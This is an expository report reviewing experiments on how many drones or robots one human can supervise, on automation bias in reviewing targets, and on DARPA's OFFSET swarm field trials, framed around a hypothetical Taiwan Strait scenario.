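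The limit also depends on which result one cares about. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, had people run a simulated urban search and rescue mission with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Total performance rose from 4 robots to 8, then fell from 8 to 12. With each increase in team size, performance per robot declined and workload rose. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, report the same pattern. The two papers share four authors and word the result almost identically, so they are better counted as one finding.

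The team got the most done with eight robots, although each robot contributed less than in a team of four. A planner with cheap drones might accept that, but one who wanted each vehicle well supervised would choose a smaller team, because the operator of eight was already working harder and getting less from each robot. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a similar gap in a simulated attack on air defences. When researchers penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by slow human decisions, the best number of aircraft was two to four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

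Hunt and colleagues argue that no one swarm size can serve as a general limit, citing a 2018 paper by Chandarana, Lewis, Sycara and Scherer on missions made up of several jobs.

### Watching and handing over

In most of these experiments, the same person watched the vehicles and dealt with their problems. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) describes an experiment that split the two jobs. Its 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated self-driving cars in a suburb modelled on the English city of Coventry. When a car seemed to need help, the participant passed it to a remote operator and went back to watching.

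People had the highest situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They could handle a temporary increase to nine without a significant loss of performance. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage, often misjudging which situations needed help and handing over cars unnecessarily. Having fewer vehicles per operator therefore doesn't guarantee good supervision, at least when monitoring is the operator's only task.

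The result suggests that relieving operators of all intervention would probably not allow ratios of 1:20 or more. If Taiwan had 10,500 vehicles active, as in the earlier illustration, a ratio of 1:6 would require 1,750 watchers at a time, plus the people who took over the difficult cases. However, cars in traffic need closer watching than drones circling over open water, because a problem in traffic can turn into a crash within seconds.

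People can struggle with even a second vehicle. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a poster from the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports on six operators of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Five of the six violated airspace limits when they managed more than one. Operators also misdiagnosed some faults, missed others, and struggled to avoid tunnel vision while dealing with a problem. Their pupils widened as the number of drones rose, a sign of greater mental effort. Six people are too few to establish a general limit, but the contrast with twelve missiles shows that the number of vehicles means little without a description of the job.

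Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center ran into this difficulty when they studied supervisors for civilian drones and air taxis. According to the magazine Aerospace America, operators who saw mock-ups of a ten-vehicle screen said that monitoring so many would significantly reduce their attention. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. Because the mock-ups were static and the operators were giving opinions, the study does not establish that more than four aircraft would be a problem, as a consultant who heard the researchers' presentation took it to mean. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number of vehicles an operator can manage depends on what the operator has to do.

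Communication can be a large part of the operator's job. Urban Air Mobility News mentions research in which communication requirements affected performance and workload more than the number of aircraft did, but it does not name the study. A swarm commander would also have to report to headquarters and coordinate with neighbouring units, tasks that most experiments on fleet size leave out.

### When the swarm changes size

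Most experiments keep the number of vehicles fixed during a task. In war, that number would fall as the enemy shot drones down and jump when reinforcements arrived. Hunt and colleagues, at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham, tested whether such changes affect the operator beyond the effect of swarm size.

Thirty-four people took part online, in two studies. They watched seven-second clips of drone swarms in which one drone vanished, then named the missing drone's colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. The 16 people in the first study saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, which grew or shrank by two between clips or stayed the same size. The 18 people in the second saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of 4 to 16 between clips.

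Hunt and colleagues found that people tended to report a higher workload after a small cut in the swarm's size, an effect they call workload residue. After a small increase, people reported a workload no higher than when the size had not changed, which they call easing in. Both effects appeared with changes of two drones and to some extent with changes of four, but not with larger ones. People identified the missing drone less accurately when a swarm suddenly grew by eight, and slightly more accurately when it shrank by eight.

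Taken at face value, the results suggest that a commander who loses drones one or two at a time gets little immediate relief from having fewer to watch, so a staffing plan that assumed the work would shrink with the swarm would be too optimistic. Large reinforcements would be riskier, because the commander might miss more just as the new drones arrived. Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones in small steps, but that would be hard to do in an attack meant to overwhelm a fleet's defences, which needs many drones at once.

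A less dramatic explanation for the workload ratings is that people who rate one clip after another may start from their last answer and adjust it too little. A clip of ten drones would then get a higher rating after a clip of twelve than after a clip of eight, even if it took the same effort. People would notice a large change and adjust fully, which would explain why the effect disappears when the number changes a lot. The participants' comments do not settle which explanation is right. Several described relief when the number fell, although some also said that the changes threw them off.

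Even if the effect is real, naming a colour is a poor substitute for commanding drones. The participants gave no orders, and losing a drone did not affect the next clip. Hunt and colleagues say they did not intend to model real drone failures, which software could often report automatically. They add that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems. They also assumed that only the previous clip mattered, whereas a swarm under fire may suffer a long run of losses. The paper reports averages and standard errors but no significance tests.

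The task also leaves out the work that a loss creates. When a real drone disappears, the commander may need to find out what shot it down, decide whether the others should change course, and fill the gap it left. The commander's workload could therefore rise as the swarm shrinks, for reasons unrelated to residue.

### Interfaces that might raise the limit

Designers hope to raise the limit by changing what the operator sees and how they give orders. Xu and colleagues built FleetScape for a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the room. The wearer sees drones moving around a miniature city and can zoom in on one, steer it by hand or draw it a new route. In the main trial, six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, inspected simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each time.

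The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next. They also asked about the condition of the drones, such as how many had stopped, why, and how many would probably stop within the next minute.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
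| Awareness of the drones' condition (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Reported workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Doubling the fleet from five drones to ten almost doubled the work done, but the pilots lost much of their awareness of the drones' condition. Someone judging by output alone might therefore assign pilots too many drones. Xu and colleagues also used times measured in the simulator to calculate a fan-out of 10.6 drones per pilot, which they regard as an upper limit. Awareness fell considerably even though ten drones was within that limit. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few pilots and their scores varied widely.

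Some of the fall in output per drone at fifteen drones probably came from running out of points to inspect, which makes it weaker evidence of operator overload. The simulated buildings had 532 inspection points, so fifteen drones could average at most about 35 each, even with a perfect operator.

As the fleet grew, the pilots also drifted towards something like management by exception, though no one had ordered the change. With five drones they had time to improve routes and intervene by hand, but with fifteen they left more to the software and responded to alerts. One said that with a large fleet his priority was to keep everything safe and that he had little capacity left for strategy.

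When something went wrong while the pilot was busy, FleetScape's drones could avoid one another, hold their position or fly home on their own. But an attack boat that stops in the middle of the Strait becomes an easy target. The simulated drones lost satellite positioning one after another, and a pilot could steer only one at a time. If jamming instead affected ten drones at once and each needed 30 seconds of steering, the last would wait four and a half minutes for help.

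The trial cannot show whether mixed reality raises the limit, because every pilot used the same interface. Testing that would require a second group or session with an ordinary screen. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, by Lim, Choi and colleagues, reports such a comparison for a different design. Thirty volunteers flew simulated reconnaissance and strike missions with several aircraft, using either a conventional control station or one that adapted to where they were looking and what the aircraft were doing. The researchers compared the two stations using eye-tracking and task performance. If an interface lowers workload with the same number of aircraft, operators could plausibly control more, but only an experiment that added aircraft could confirm it.

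Two of the FleetScape pilots suggested sorting drones into groups and controlling each group as a unit, which is a step towards ordering by tactics. Hunt and colleagues write that heatmaps and other displays that summarise a group can reduce workload, although not every operator prefers them. A clear overall picture can also hide trouble with one vehicle. As the fleet grew, the FleetScape pilots became better at saying which buildings had drones working on them, but worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces. The first question may have become easier, since fifteen drones spread over five buildings leave few buildings without one. Even so, an operator may know roughly where the swarm is and still have lost track of what it has done.

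An operator can also help a swarm by giving it information. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes a tablet interface on which people marked hazards unknown to a robotic swarm as it searched for a target. One mark can serve every robot, so the operator's work need not increase with the number of vehicles. A commander in the Strait could mark a minefield or a ferry lane in the same way.

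With plain-language tasking, a commander might say "search the harbour and stay clear of the ferry lane", and a language model would turn the sentence into commands for the vehicles. This could be quicker than drawing on a map, but it introduces a new kind of error. For example, the software might treat the lane as closed only where a ferry is currently sailing, and produce a plan that looks sensible but crosses it. Because one sentence can direct a whole group, a single misreading could send forty boats to the wrong place.

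Rare misreadings would be particularly hard to guard against, because the commander would have little reason to expect one in any particular order. If a commander gave 30 orders an hour and the software misread one in a hundred, a mistake would occur about once every three hours and twenty minutes. Showing the interpreted order on the map before the vehicles moved would give the commander a chance to catch the error, but it would take back some of the time saved. A good test of such an interface would be to insert misread orders deliberately and count how many the commander stopped. FleetScape's pilots used hand-held controllers, so their results do not show how well commanders would catch misread orders.

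### What a laboratory leaves out

FleetScape's sessions lasted seven minutes, and Cummings and Mitchell's lasted half an hour. A military watch can last eight hours, and operators may start the next one after a night of air raids. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to prolonged supervision or to emergencies and military missions. They also note that delayed signals and poor video from real drones would lengthen each interaction and reduce the number of drones a person could handle.

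Xu and colleagues suspect that pilots in the simulator had a weaker sense of jeopardy because they knew nobody would be hurt. Operators near the front would also have to give some of their attention to staying alive. Chen and Joyner, whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, came closest to reproducing this by having people act as gunners, firing at targets while managing a ground robot. Performance fell when the combined tasks became too demanding and partly recovered when the robot could run largely by itself.

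A military crew that had practised together for months would probably do better than volunteers who had just learned the controls, and might exceed the laboratory limits. But experience can also make people more cautious about how many drones they accept. Most of FleetScape's professional pilots considered five realistic for actual flights, while some of the amateurs preferred fifteen. One licensed pilot was comfortable with five, called ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

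Laboratory faults follow a script or arise by chance, but an enemy can choose when to cause them. The ScanEagle operators had difficulty whenever two or more errors occurred together. Chinese forces that knew this could jam one group of drones just as decoys approached another. An operator who had managed twelve vehicles through a morning of unrelated faults might then lose control of both groups within a minute.

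## Experiments on whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

An operator with a single vehicle and plenty of time can still approve a bad attack. Suppose software proposes 200 targets and 2 per cent of them, or four, are mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes approves the other two.

The same reviewer will also reject some correct proposals. If they reject 5 per cent of the 196 correct ones, they block about ten valid attacks while stopping two mistaken ones. The reviewer and the software together make about twelve errors, compared with four for the software alone. A commander may still want the reviewer, because an attack on a crowded ferry is far worse than a missed landing craft.

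The example assumes that the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. In experiments, the share varies with the software's reliability, the length of the watch, the design of the screen and how much of the work the reviewer still does.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A commander makes an error of commission by approving an attack on a ferry because the software calls it a troop transport, and an error of omission by overlooking a boat heading for the rocks because no alarm has sounded.

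Before building a full simulator for Mary Cummings's work on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, the researchers gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose the best missile for a new target. Each student did this once with the computer's ranking of the candidates and once without it. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer could not take into account an intelligence report they had.

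The students decided faster with the ranking, but no more accurately overall. Those with a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those with a correct one, yet took no longer. This suggests that many of them did not stop to consider the conflict between the ranking and the report. Weighing the report may also have been harder, so the ranking may not explain all of the extra mistakes. The researchers were worried enough to leave recommendations out of the next version, which showed only the available missiles.

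In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with computer advice did better than pilots without it when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong.

A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor automation less closely than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they would for a swarm commander most of the time. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

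Reliable software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A commander has good reason to trust software that has been right all week, but that trust leaves the commander poorly prepared to catch a mistake.

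### Long watches and rare mistakes

People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes the classic experiment, which was prompted by the lapses of wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15 per cent of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

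Mackworth's figures do not apply directly to someone approving targets in a battle, who is much busier than someone watching a dial. They are more relevant to the hours before a battle. A commander whose drones have patrolled an empty sea since midnight may be least alert when the first ships appear.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

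This matters for target review because better software makes mistakes rarer. Suppose that a reviewer of 200 proposals missed errors at the same rates as the people searching for tools. If the software were wrong 10 per cent of the time, about three of the 20 errors would get through. If it were wrong 1 per cent of the time, there would be two errors, and an average of 0.6 would get through. Cutting the software's error rate tenfold would therefore reduce wrong attacks only about fivefold. A planner who assumed that reviewers always catch half of the mistakes would expect a tenfold reduction.

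### Losing track while the machine does the work

People who let a machine do a job can lose the understanding they need to take over again. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. They varied how much control people kept, then made the program fail.

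After the failure, people with lower situation awareness made slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. They still knew what was on the screen, and the loss was mainly in understanding what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people were watching decisions being made instead of working through them. Under the working test for meaningful supervision, the operators were less able to judge what they saw.

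Automation's effect on supervisors depends on which part of the job the machine takes over. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people worked on a simulation at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. While everything worked, people performed best when the computer carried out decisions, but they recovered less well from failures than people who carried out decisions themselves. When the computer chose between options, people reported less workload and had better situation awareness, perhaps because they had more time to look around.

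Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues later combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, the general lesson of this research is that more automation brings greater benefits when a system works and greater problems when it fails. In the meta-analysis, these problems were most likely once software went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. A drone makes this change when it goes from marking a ship on the map to proposing an attack on it.

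Using less automation would not remove every problem. Researchers compared three increasingly automated aids with manual control. People had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three.

### Seconds to object

When time runs short, management by consent lets targets escape and management by exception lets attacks go ahead unreviewed. Suppose the 200 proposals arrive so fast that the reviewer can examine only half, the four mistakes are spread evenly, and the reviewer again catches half of the mistakes they examine. For simplicity, suppose also that they never reject a correct proposal.

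| Arrangement | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all 200 examined | 196 | 2 | 0 |
| Consent, 100 examined | 98 | 1 | 98 |
| Exception, 100 examined | 196 | 3 | 0 |

The consent row assumes that the operator lets unexamined proposals lapse. That would be hard to do while 98 valid targets, perhaps landing craft full of troops, escaped. An operator who instead approved the hundred unexamined proposals would get the same result as under exception.

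Real operators sometimes approve actions they have not properly checked. Olson and Sarter tested 30 airline pilots in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001). Each flew eight simulated descents in which an instruction from air traffic control, or the automation's way of carrying it out, conflicted with what the flight required. The pilots could refuse the proposed action but often did not notice the conflict, especially under time pressure. Requiring an operator's consent therefore does not ensure that the operator understands the proposal.

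Time pressure may also make people rely on software more often. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested this with a missile-strike planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Under time pressure, planners used the automation significantly more often, but their strategies did not change significantly. More frequent use becomes a mistake when the software is wrong and the planner has no time to find out.

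Management by exception may also lead operators to check attacks less carefully, because they might feel less responsible for an attack they failed to veto than for one they approved. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. The effect is plausible, but the research did not involve drone operators.

Ruff and colleagues' results conflict with Cummings and Mitchell's, and they do not settle which rule is safer. No known experiment gives people the same stream of armed-drone proposals under both rules, with seconds to respond, and counts the mistaken attacks. Until someone runs one, the best argument for requiring consent is that a drone holds fire if a distracted operator fails to respond.

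### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The largest experiment on military AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Japan but not Taiwan. Each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

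People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answers 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

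The curve shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often they were wrong. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, someone who changed their answer may have corrected a mistake. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The results on difficulty are more useful for the Strait. People changed their answers more often when the aircraft were harder to identify, which is also when they were least able to check the advice.

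Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

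Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when its advice was wrong, the AI misled cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task. At that rate, a cadet would resist about eleven in twelve wrong suggestions, far more than the reviewer who catches half.

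A swarm commander would probably do worse than the cadets, who had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Targeting software would normally show its proposal first. The measure also counts only people who abandoned a right answer. It leaves out cadets who misidentified an aircraft and then received advice that agreed with the mistake, although in war the attack would still go ahead.

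It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage comes from military training. They identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. The statistical adjustment allows for this difference, but others, such as motivation or the three years between the surveys, could still explain some of the advantage. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but acknowledge they have not proved it.

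Both groups also appeared to reject good advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but the trial counts suggest that the true rate was much lower. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include the many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, also finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject reliable software.

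Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but that depends on test results predicting performance in the field. They may not, because Chinese forces would have every reason to use decoys and camouflage that the tests had not covered.

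### What helps people catch errors

Human supervision works best when the person knows something the machine does not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient's background, or both. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the background information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

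A commander who sees only the drone's picture and the drone's label for it is in much the same position as a radiologist with an X-ray and an AI prediction. A commander who also has the ferry timetable, or a report from a coastguard ship, can catch errors that the picture alone would not reveal. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that assigning each case to either the person or the AI is often better than having them share it. In the Strait, software might handle warships at sea and leave anything near a ferry route to the commander. This would fail if the software misclassified a ferry as a warship and never passed the case on.

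Screen design also affects whether supervisors catch mistakes. Sarter and Schroeder advised that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the situation instead of recommending an action. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A swarm display could ask the commander to classify the ship before showing the software's label, as the aircraft experiments did, but that would lengthen each approval and reduce the number of drones one person could handle.

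Periodically handing work back to people can prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A commander might personally direct one group of drones for ten minutes in every hour. This would keep the commander's understanding fresh, but the other groups would get less attention during that time.

The evidence on training is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, while the West Point results suggest that a military education might reduce it. Experience does not help consistently either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experienced pilots may have learned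 from years of reliable alarms to assume that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that poor interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

### When many drones make the same mistake

A swarm with an average error rate of 2 per cent may still make its errors in clusters, because drones that run the same software and look at the same kind of ship in the same light are likely to make the same mistake. This is an inference from how such software works, since none of the experiments above tested it with drone supervisors.

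Two extreme cases each involve 200 proposals. In the first, every proposal has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, so the average is four errors and the chance of ten or more is below 1 per cent. In the second, the proposals come from ten groups of twenty drones. Each group looks at one type of ship, and the software has a 2 per cent chance of misidentifying that type, which would make all twenty proposals wrong. The average is still four errors, but there is an 82 per cent chance of none and an 18 per cent chance of twenty or more.

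The reviewer's catch rate can hide the same problem. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes on average may always recognise one type of ferry and never recognise another. If the machine made twenty wrong proposals about one of those types, the reviewer would stop all of them or none. An accurate average of "two errors per 200 proposals after review" would therefore be a poor guide to how many errors get through on a particular day.

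Agreement between the drones could make mistakes harder for a supervisor to catch. When twenty drones with the same software and the same view all label a ship a troop transport, they provide little more evidence than one drone would, but a supervisor could mistake them for twenty independent sources. The radiologists who treated the AI's reading as independent of their own made a similar mistake. An enemy could exploit this weakness, because a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool the others.

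Shared mistakes can be easier for the supervisor to stop, because a commander who recognises the ferry in one proposal can halt the whole group with one order. Twenty unrelated errors would each have to be spotted separately. The single order only works if the display shows that the proposals rest on the same judgement and the order arrives before the attack. Mixing drones with different software would make identical errors less likely, but the commander would then have to learn the weaknesses of each type.

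## DARPA's OFFSET field trials

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated vehicles, which block one another's path or crash only if programmed to. DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme put large swarms of real vehicles under one person's control. The programme began in 2017 and included six field exercises, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The goal was for infantry units to use swarms of about 250 drones in cities, as Steinquest (2021) reported in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*.

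Two teams, which DARPA called integrators, each built a complete swarm of small aircraft and ground robots. Raytheon BBN led one team, which included Oregon State University and the software company SIFT, and Northrop Grumman led the other. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) lists an indoor test in New York in March 2018 and then five exercises at military training sites. The last was in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, in a mock town about 300 metres across with about 45 buildings.

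Raytheon's team used up to 55 aircraft and 30 ground robots in December 2019, and later up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots at Fort Campbell. The team could also add up to 100 simulated vehicles, which it commanded in the same way as the real ones.

Before the last exercise, Janes reported that each team would try to have one operator control more than 200 vehicles. Neither published result reached that number. According to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, Raytheon's operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones. Taranta and colleagues, who worked on Northrop's swarm, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They blame logistics, not technology, for the failure to reach 250.

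### Ordering a swarm by tactics

Raytheon's swarm commander worked in an upstairs room, out of sight of the vehicles, and wore a virtual reality headset. The headset showed a miniature three-dimensional model of the town, with a symbol for each vehicle. The commander could point at a symbol to see that vehicle's battery level, radio link and current task. Sounds and spoken messages announced new threats, disabled vehicles and failed orders.

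The team did much of the planning before the mission. It wrote a mission plan, tried it out in a simulator and divided it into phases, which the commander started one at a time. Typically, the swarm surveyed the buildings in the first phase, located an important target in the second and secured it in the third. The commander could not restructure the plan during the mission, so he or she responded to new information by ordering extra tactics.

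To order a tactic, the commander chose a behaviour from a menu and pointed to a building or drew an area. The commander could name particular vehicles or a labelled group, or leave the choice to the dispatcher, a program that picked nearby vehicles with suitable sensors. The vehicles then planned their own routes. The aircraft could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so one that ran low on power could request a replacement and fly home without the commander's help. In the Oregon State University podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, a professor there who helped lead the team, compares the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it to the conditions.

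The vehicles also tried to resolve their own traffic jams. If a vehicle stayed blocked for long, the commander could order a "nudge", which made an aircraft climb before planning a new route. Jams were common because so many vehicles left from the same place. Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explains that the launch zone grew with each exercise, but the space per vehicle did not necessarily grow, and errors in satellite positioning made tight spacing risky. A force launching attack boats from a small harbour could face a similar problem.

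Ordering by tactics worked well only when the commander could leave the choice of vehicles to the dispatcher. At one point the dispatcher was assigning real and simulated aircraft to the same orders while people were working near the real ones. The commander had to pick out the simulated aircraft by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The swarm had not changed in size, but the commander was now tasking individual vehicles instead of ordering tactics. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles raised their workload, and one called it tedious and error-prone.

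### The people behind the commander

The commander was the only person sending orders to the swarm, but many other people kept it running. On Raytheon's team, spotters watched for danger in the field, while others swapped batteries and looked after the vehicles. Another person set up the dispatcher in a separate area. When enough disabled aircraft had returned, someone walked through the launch zone with a Bluetooth device to revive them.

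Other people also made some of the commander's decisions. One team member told the commander which plan and tactics to issue, for example a survey of a particular building. The commander confirmed the instruction, checked that people were clear of the launch area and sent the order. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues outside the headset added to their workload.

The published study of Raytheon's commanders doesn't give the total crew size, but Taranta and colleagues give it for Northrop's team. They use "swarm commander" differently, to mean the person who wrote and revised the plan without directly controlling any vehicles. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, a health engineer dealt with faults and the radio network, and a field operations officer ran launches, recovery and safety. Eight or nine support staff and a network engineer assisted these four.

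The whole crew was 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, a ratio of about 1:13, while the operator-to-drone ratio was 1:174. Taranta and colleagues write that they settled on these roles by finding out how much responsibility one person could handle without becoming overloaded. Their account implies that one person could not handle mission planning, tactics and fault diagnosis together.

Better equipment could shrink the crew. At Fort Campbell, Northrop's team also tested Hive, a trailer that stored, charged, launched and recovered drones automatically. It had only two landing pads, so it suited a steady flow of a few aircraft better than the mass launch needed for an attack meant to arrive all at once. One-way attack drones don't return, so a unit that used them would need fewer people for recovery and recharging.

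### How the study estimated workload

The best evidence on the commanders themselves comes from *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). "Heterogeneous" means the swarm mixed different kinds of vehicle. The study covers two commanders over twelve of Raytheon's shifts during the last exercise. Rain forced the team to hold four of those shifts in a hotel conference room, with simulated vehicles only.

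Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and practised with it for three to eight hours a week. The researchers belonged to the same team, so nobody in the study was independent of the swarm. Adams and colleagues explain that a team member had to act as commander because of cost, safety and unfinished technology. The results therefore show what experts could do, and a newly trained sailor or soldier would probably do worse.

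The researchers estimated workload with an algorithm that Adams had helped develop in earlier laboratory work. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, the algorithm estimated the commander's cognitive, auditory, speech and physical workload. It combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into one score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

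The equipment left large gaps in the data. The headset had no eye tracker and did not fit over one, so the researchers used an average for visual workload, taken from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. That figure stayed the same whether the commander was resting or searching the display for a lost vehicle. Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a main source of workload, and one commander rated it the most important of the five components.

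Other parts of the score had problems too. The team recorded no speech on two days and lost most of the speech data from a later shift. The noise meter failed during every shift, and in the five shifts with usable readings, only 22 per cent of the data were good. The researchers replaced the rest with random values that resembled the good ones. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rate and breathing, which made the algorithm overestimate their physical effort. The missing visual peaks would make the score too low and the stress would make it too high, and there is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

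The algorithm's neural networks had also been trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Adams and colleagues argue that the scores still rose and fell with the commander's tasks, which supports using them to compare different moments. The exact number of minutes with scores above 60 is less reliable.

### Overload by the minute

Across the twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 per cent) showed overload, and the rest fell in the normal range. (The paper's figure is 3.2 per cent, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) At five seconds each, the overload estimates add up to about half an hour.

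A selection of shifts shows how little the overall percentage reveals. "First" and "second" are the two commanders.

| Shift | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | First | 80 simulated | 5 of 574 (0.9%) |
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 11 November, 18:00 | First | Up to 93 simulated | 0 of 234 |
| 16 November, 10:00 | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
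| 17 November, 12:00 | Second | Up to 118 physical or 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 17 November, 14:00 | First | 31 physical | 0 of 757 |
| 18 November, 10:00 | Second | 27 physical | 25 of 1,094 (2.3%) |

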